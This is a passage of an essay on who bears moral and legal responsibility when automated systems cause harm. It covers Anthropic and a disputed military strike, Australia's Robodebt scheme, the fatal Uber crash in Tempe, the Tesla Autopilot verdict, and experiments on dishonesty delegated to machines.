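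The Pentagon has not released the facts that would show whether Anthropic contributed to this strike. If Claude did nothing that affected the choice of the school, Gardner would not count the company as complicit in those deaths. Kutz might still hold it accountable as a participant in the bombing campaign, much as he does Miriam in her university laboratory. Anthropic could answer that it sells a general product and does not share the campaign's aims. That answer is less convincing because the company adapted its terms for national security work.

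In the form that survived its critics, the complicity objection also depends on whether a supplier could have prevented the error without undue burden. Anthropic could not have corrected a classified database, but a supplier could make its help conditional on the quality of the evidence as well as on human approval. For example, it could require the system to display the date of the newest image behind each recommendation, or require the customer to report serious mistakes so that engineers can learn from them. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two prohibitions and might well have rejected these conditions too. The company would then have had to decide whether to supply the system at all.

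Palantir's position is in some ways weaker, because it built the program in which the school became a recommended target. Its statement about the underlying data may settle who is liable under the contract. But two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. If Palantir's staff knew that officers were counting on Maven to catch old intelligence, they should have told the officers plainly that it would not. No one has publicly reported whether they knew.

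Refusing can be expensive. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the next supplier will have noticed. People deserve less blame for taking part when someone threatens them with ruin, so a government that punishes refusals also gives its suppliers a better excuse. Anthropic itself can make little use of that excuse for its earlier choices, since it entered military work in 2024, before any such threat. (That a competitor would have replaced it is the arms dealer's excuse again.)

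The dispute also came too late for a refusal to affect the first day of the war. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products, but it gave them up to 180 days to do so. A supplier that wants a say in how officers check their targets has to get it before the officers depend on the software.

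## Robodebt and automated benefit decisions

In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, officials set out to remove the person who would have checked each decision. From 2015 to 2019 the government claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023. In her overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), she calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

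### Dividing a year's wages by 26

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office, but they may give a single total for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, compared the employers' reports with its own records of recipients' earnings. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

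Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims a benefit until June. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. She now appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. She owes nothing, but if the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented but typical rule), the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in all. A 10 per cent penalty adds A$552.50.

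If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the same division would have produced the right answer. Averaging also does little harm to people with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular wages. An expert who examined the method for the Royal Commission points out in Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

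This calculation does not require an intelligent machine. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as a set of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Matthias excused the makers of learning machines because they cannot foresee what their machines will do, but anyone could have predicted this woman's debt by doing the arithmetic by hand. Officials still delegated a decision, since a debt could take effect without anyone considering whether the person owed it.

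### Moving the burden of proof

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Before Robodebt, its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It could save money on that scale only if its staff did very little of the work.

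By law, Centrelink was supposed to prove a debt, as Austaxpolicy explains, but recipients now had to disprove one. They needed records from as long as five years before, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it sent many letters to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so officials could expect to raise most debts without hearing from the recipient.

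People who did respond could still have their income averaged. If a woman confirmed that her employer's yearly total was correct, as it was in the example above, the system averaged it and raised a debt against her. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging. The system also sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name, which is how Ruth lost her income in the imaginary benefits office. Even without such errors, the program would have produced false debts, because averaging was the rule it was meant to apply.

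The commission considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This is true of the officers who used to ask employers for records, but less so of the many temporary workers the department later hired to handle enquiries, because adding staff did not change the rule.

### What lawyers, officials and ministers knew

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Human Services proposed it to two ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, in a minute that mentioned the need for new legislation. Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and consider the necessary changes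 to the law.

By 3 March a draft of the proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the department would keep assessing income as before. The predicted savings had hardly changed, and Holmes finds it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. Cabinet approved the scheme.

From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By Christmas newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and there was an account of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, to explain what averaging was doing. Holmes thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. *Administrative law and Centrelink’s “robodebt” system* (Butt, 2017) notes that in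 December Tudge had announced, as a success, that reducing officers' involvement had greatly increased the number of discrepancies.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, then began an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was permissible as a last resort, though the opinion cited no statute or case. Officials handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed them, and they falsely told him that Human Services had since changed its process. In April 2017 he reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available. Ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the scheme departed from the Ombudsman's own guide to good practice in automated decisions.

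Some people identified the mistake and said so. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases without appealing and kept averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first warning, and only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised against it.

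### Refunds and findings

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more, after the claimants reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission. The package of measures that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub calculates that by 2023 the scheme had instead cost the government A$565 million.

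Holding individuals to account took longer. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first declined to investigate because it did not expect to find significant new evidence. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that it also pointed out that it could not impose sanctions, whereas the Australian Public Service Commission could. In 2024, the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

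The National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its decision and began an investigation in April 2025. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, it found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the rest of the evidence was too weak.

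The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that he was accused of knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the investigation cleared him of this. But corruption is a narrow charge, and a minister innocent of it may still have to explain why he did not ask more questions. Morrison had signed a minute about changing the law, and within two weeks a draft stated that no change was needed. If officials had reassured him, that partly excuses him, though he was entitled to see the advice.

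Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017, and that she called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing".

### Two factories and a river

Robodebt is a clear example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 in writing about government. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* reports 39 witnesses at the anti-corruption commission's private hearings: 28 public servants, four employees of the consultancy PwC, an ombudsman and the six people Holmes had referred. The people who knew what was wrong often lacked the power to act on it. The lawyers of 2014 understood the problem with the proposal but could not stop it, and a tribunal member could cancel a debt but not the scheme.

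Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a formal way to find someone responsible in such cases. They begin with a strict test, under which an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and she had some choice that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Suppose two factories stand on a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. If both factories decide at the same moment and both dump their waste, neither is responsible under this test, because the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway.

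Now let factory A decide first and factory B decide with knowledge of A's choice. Write a = 1 if A dumps and b = 1 if B dumps. The condition for A's responsibility is then

R(A) = (a ∨ b) ∧ ∃a′ ∀b′ ¬(a′ ∨ b′)

The first part means that somebody dumped. The second means that A had a choice, a′, that would have kept the river clean whatever B then chose. This second part is always false for A, because B could dump anyway. But B already knows what A has done, so B can save the fish if A has refrained.

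| Factory A | Factory B | Fish | Responsible for the deaths | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | Live | – | – |
| Refrains | Dumps | Die | B | – |
| Dumps | Refrains | Die | Nobody | A |
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody | A |

The last column is Jiang and Naumov's proposal. A could not guarantee that the fish would live, but by refraining it could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. With three factories there can be a gap at the second level as well, and a third level closes it. They prove that if n agents each act once, in a known order, someone is always responsible at level n or below. Checking whether responsibility up to level d closes every gap gets harder with each added level (the problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete).

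The alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths by acting together. Jiang and Naumov object that the group's members can then blame one another. Their own method usually picks out an individual, but it gives odd answers. In the third row of the table, A has poisoned the river by itself, and most people would simply say that A killed the fish. The method requires a second level because the original test is so strict. In the fourth row, B dumps 20 kilograms of poison and is not responsible at any level, because the fish were already doomed.

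The idea applies better to offices than to rivers. In another of their examples, a reviewer who neglects a conference paper is responsible for the missing review, but if nobody has assigned a reviewer, the committee chair is responsible for the gap. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who raised a false debt without checking it would have been at fault. Once the designers removed the officer, nobody at that point in the process could be blamed, and the designers were responsible for that.

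The factories also know all the relevant facts, whereas in Robodebt some people kept facts from others. Jiang and Naumov show that a gap can shrink when people decide in sequence, because those who decide later know more. An official who misleads the next person removes this advantage. He may also give that person a good excuse, in which case he is responsible for that excuse. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that departments attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to the proposals they circulate, so a minister who received the advice could not claim to be unaware of it.

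### Laundering a decision

Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap in that someone deserves the blame and has hidden the fact. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term in 2019 to describe cases such as school districts that judge teachers by a program's scores. Roughly, someone launders their agency when they give a person or process actual power over a matter for which they are responsible, and attribute to it some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability. Doing this must also obscure their own responsibility, so that other people find it harder to demand an account from them.

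Robodebt clearly meets the first condition, because the system raised debts that no officer had considered. It meets the second in an unusual way. Ministers vouched for the system's reliability, especially once they had the Ombudsman's report, but they insisted that nothing had changed instead of claiming that a clever new machine had found the debts.

The third condition fits the department's treatment of recipients. The debt notices did not explain the sum, so a woman whose wages the system had averaged could not find out what anyone had done or who had decided to do it. The department used the system as cover, but officials also defended averaging by saying they used it only when a recipient had not taken the opportunity to provide information, which made the debt look like the result of her silence. The book club's customer in Dickson's story also gets deeper into trouble with every demand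 he disputes, but unlike the woman, he knows that the trouble began with a book.

The concept of agency laundering explains why recipients found it so hard to object, but it does little to explain why the scheme survived for years after lawyers had objected to it. Most of what happened inside the government was not agency laundering. An official who leaves averaging out of a cabinet proposal, or misleads an ombudsman about legal advice, is deceiving people in the ordinary way and could have done the same about a scheme run entirely by clerks.

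### A person for every decision

Officials can presumably design responsibility into a process as well as out of it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a public body must assign full responsibility for every decision involving an automated system to human beings. They start from Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which a civil servant carries out lawful orders as if he agreed with them and in return bears little of the blame, provided that the chain of command leads up to someone the public can hold to account. This works because people care about their rank, pay and liberty. A program cannot take a place in the chain because its operators can rewrite or delete any response it has to punishment.

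Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake a machine for a moral agent. They think these sinks result from design choices and are therefore avoidable. Their framework requires clear lines of human accountability, and staff who can verify that the system works, even if they don't understand its inner workings. For example, if a program marks where two documents disagree, a person can check it by reading both. The framework also requires public bodies to use artificial intelligence only where it does not weaken their legitimacy or long-term stability.

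Robodebt would have failed the second requirement. Checking a sample of averaged debts against payslips would have revealed the error, but the department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilot. The first requirement would have achieved less. Departmental secretaries and ministers were already known to be in charge, and nobody mistook the system for a moral agent, yet for years the people in charge gave false or evasive answers. Naming a responsible person helps only if somebody outside the organisation can make that person answer. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a body to audit automated decisions and a change in the law so that the government can discipline agency heads after they have left.

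A named person may also lack the power to do anything. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this danger, citing work on moral crumple zones, and say that good design only makes a just distribution of responsibility possible. An Australian program that assesses how much home care elderly people need often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its results, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese report on a study by Australia's Centre for Public Integrity. Putting an assessor's name on each decision would not by itself get pensioners more care.

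The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that even people with more power may not use it. From about 2005 to 2019 the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. In the later years it selected claims for checking with a risk model that learned from past cases and treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An employee reviewed each selected claim but had no information about why it had scored high. The model helped decide whom to suspect, but people wrote, applied and defended the rule that ruined the parents. Under this rule, officials demanded a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

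Schmitz and Bryson partly answer this, because they also want bureaucracies to keep people with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question instructions or blow the whistle. Automation tends to move discretion from many officials to the few who design the system. But Weber's bargain, in which officials obey and escape blame, discourages potential objectors from speaking up. On the accounts of complicity discussed earlier, an employee who knowingly helps to collect false debts shares the blame, whatever the organisation has promised her. An organisation that wants its staff to object has to tell them so and listen to their objections.

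Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks that recent Australian reforms protect individuals better than before but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in early November. A duty to explain might have exposed Robodebt within weeks, since anyone who had worked for only half the year could have seen that dividing her annual wages by 26 did not give her actual income for each fortnight.

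## The fatal Uber crash in Tempe and the blaming of the operator

Robodebt's designers removed the officer who would have checked each debt, but Uber kept a person in each of its self-driving test cars to watch the road and take over if the software failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors cleared Uber and charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

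### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

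| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
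| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A system has to compare an object's present position with its earlier ones to work out where it is going. Uber's system discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed an object's classification, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this and trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers during tests.

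By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had calculated that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, so the software held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and prepared to slow the car gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

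The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. This evidence is rather favourable to Volvo, which ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

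### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Records from the streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

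Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She was not watching the road on either account, but if her lawyers were right, her employer's messages had distracted her. However, she had told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat.

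The board also criticised Uber severely. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second operator, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, and the change allowed the company to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who also did that job, had no experience in safety management.

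The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board looks for causes to prevent more accidents, and its rules forbid it to assign blame. But readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict, especially when that cause is one person's failure.

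### One prosecution

Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, explained in a letter that her office received the case because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had been careful enough or only that a prosecution would fail. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reports that the same letter referred Vasquez to the Tempe police for further investigation. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing program in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

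In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a less serious offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because once the company put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

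### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) bases the term "moral crumple zone" on the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is an operator who takes the blame for a failure she could barely control, and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and manage it.

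Elish develops the idea from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that cooled the system, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained through it. The backup supply failed because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

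A Los Angeles Times headline soon blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But their instruments had misled them, and the plant's managers had known about the trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and chosen to keep the reactor running. She observes that people who speak of human error usually mean the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

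She finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots responded wrongly to a stall that they should have been able to correct. Two of them had mostly flown highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it hands over control as specified, so a handover that goes badly counts as the pilot's failure. Uber's software also worked as designed when it left the emergency to Vasquez, and it gave her less warning than the pilots had.

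Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25 overdoses, where the press blamed the computer in its headlines rather than the operator. Investigators had spent months tracing that fault before the press reported it. Within days of the Tempe crash, the public saw footage of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

But Vasquez is a less sympathetic figure than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were looking at instruments that were wrong. She only had to look through the windscreen, and she could have taken control at once by touching the brake. Elish wrote before the board had finished its investigation, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen.

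The concept still fits her in part. Elish applies it to people who take the blame for accidents "not entirely in their control", and such people need not be innocent. Vasquez did not decide to switch off the Volvo's brakes, delay Uber's or remove her colleague, and nobody faced a criminal charge for those decisions. She was at fault, but she was also the only person whom the criminal courts punished for a crash that other people had made more likely. (Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so whether people generally blame the nearest human is a matter for experiments.)

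### An inattentive operator and a careless company

Brady replies that an operator who does not watch the road is at fault whatever her employer has done. Vasquez knew the rule against phones and had trained for this kind of emergency. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when the car has given no warning. That is a good defence for Jacinta, the passenger in Porter's scenario, but Vasquez would have had at least two seconds if she had been looking.

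A better defence appeals to automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB cites research showing that the more reliable a system is, the worse people become at noticing its failures. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, used this to explain why Vasquez looked at her phone so often, since the same trip had gone well 73 times. Complacency would excuse an operator whose mind wandered after half an hour of watching a car drive itself, but it is a weaker excuse for someone whose television show was playing before she reached the public road. By the last second she could no longer prevent the crash, but this resulted from a choice she had made freely, like the drunk man's loss of control.

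So Brady was right about Vasquez. Her argument does not excuse Uber, however, because one person's fault does not clear everyone else of blame. Uber's plan for emergencies depended entirely on the operator's attention, and the company had caught 18 operators with their phones in less than a year. It could therefore foresee this kind of failure, and it could have prevented it fairly cheaply, since the cars already had cameras and had carried a second operator only months before. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car again and installed a system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

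The Tempe crash meets the conditions under which the complicity objection still holds. Uber contributed to Vasquez's negligence by arranging her work so that negligence was likely and nobody would notice it. The company is also a main wrongdoer in its own right, because the car it put on a public road was less able to brake for pedestrians than when Volvo built it. Vasquez could have stopped the car in the last few seconds, but Uber's managers had about five months to reconsider after they removed the second operator.

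### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case in Florida, a jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep supervising it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

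In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed that the company was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla denied that the car was defective and blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that the jury should not have heard what its chief executive,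 Elon Musk, had publicly claimed about Autopilot. Electrek (2026) rejects this objection because Tesla had used those claims for years to sell the feature. In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the verdict would require carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would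 reduce Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### Whether percentages measure blame

A jury that divides fault can avoid making one person the crumple zone. McGee's jury found both him and Tesla at fault, since neither his recklessness nor Tesla's marketing excused the other party. But the percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide the damages. If McGee had also been drunk, the jury would presumably have raised his share and lowered Tesla's, even though Tesla would have built and advertised the same car. Blame is not a fixed total to be shared out, so a man who hires two killers is no less guilty than if he had hired one.

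The law partly recognises this, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. The $200 million is nearly five times the compensation, so the jury evidently thought Tesla had done something worse than contribute a third of an accident. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief for Tesla, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*Benavides v. Telsa, Inc*, 2026). The appeals court could agree and still leave the 33 per cent in place. Tesla would then be liable for a share of the harm, without a finding that it deserved punishment.

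A moral judgement on Tesla has to begin with what it could have foreseen. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB urged Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention. McGee's crash came about two years after that recommendation, so Tesla could hardly have been surprised that a driver looked away. It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have made him look up in time.

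Tesla and Uber also failed their drivers differently. Vasquez was a trained employee whose whole job was to expect the car to make mistakes, so she had less excuse for looking away than McGee, who was a Tesla customer. Uber could have watched her at work, so it had less excuse than Tesla for not noticing that its driver was looking away. Tesla had less power to supervise McGee, but it had a good deal of influence over what he believed the car could do.

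The jury also had no need to divide Tesla's 33 per cent among individuals, because the company will pay the whole sum. That share covers the engineers who designed Autopilot, the managers who approved it, whoever chose the name, and Musk, who promoted it. Some of them may have objected to the name or asked for better monitoring, but the verdict does not distinguish them from the others.

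## Experiments on people who delegate to machines

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee both looked away from the road while a machine was driving, and both took at least part of the blame for a death. Two crashes are too few to show whether machines generally weaken people's sense of responsibility, or whether the public generally blames the nearest human, as the idea of the moral crumple zone suggests. Psychologists and economists have studied both questions in experiments, most of which let people earn a little money by cheating or asked them to judge an imaginary mistake.

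### Reporting die rolls through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence, from 13 experiments. Most of them used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants saw a die roll on a screen, reported the number and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

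In Study 1 the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. The first group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. People in one of these three groups wrote rules that fixed what the program would report for each number on the die. People in another chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, one with some exaggerated reports, and one of all sixes. People in the last group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

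About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose training data and 15 per cent of those who used the dial. Study 2 let 801 participants decide whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Those who delegated behaved almost exactly like the participants in Study 1.

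The figure of 15 per cent slightly understates how honest the dial group was. The researchers counted people as honest only if they chose the extreme setting for accuracy, so someone who moved the dial one notch counted as a partial cheater, but may have thought that giving profit a little weight was allowed. This cannot explain most of the result, though. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half cheated as much as they could. The pattern also held when the researchers relabelled the two ends of the dial.

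### Why a vague instruction is easier to give

Many people who could profit from a lie refrain because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Köbis and colleagues call this the moral cost of cheating, and they argue that a vague instruction lowers it. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" lets the program fill in the false numbers without ever mentioning lying. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan compares this with the difference between telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form and asking them to "minimize my tax burden" while looking the other way.

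This explanation is incomplete. The people who wrote rules had to spell out their lies, yet a quarter of them cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not predicted this. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than typing a false number ten times, or perhaps people feel better when something else sends the report.

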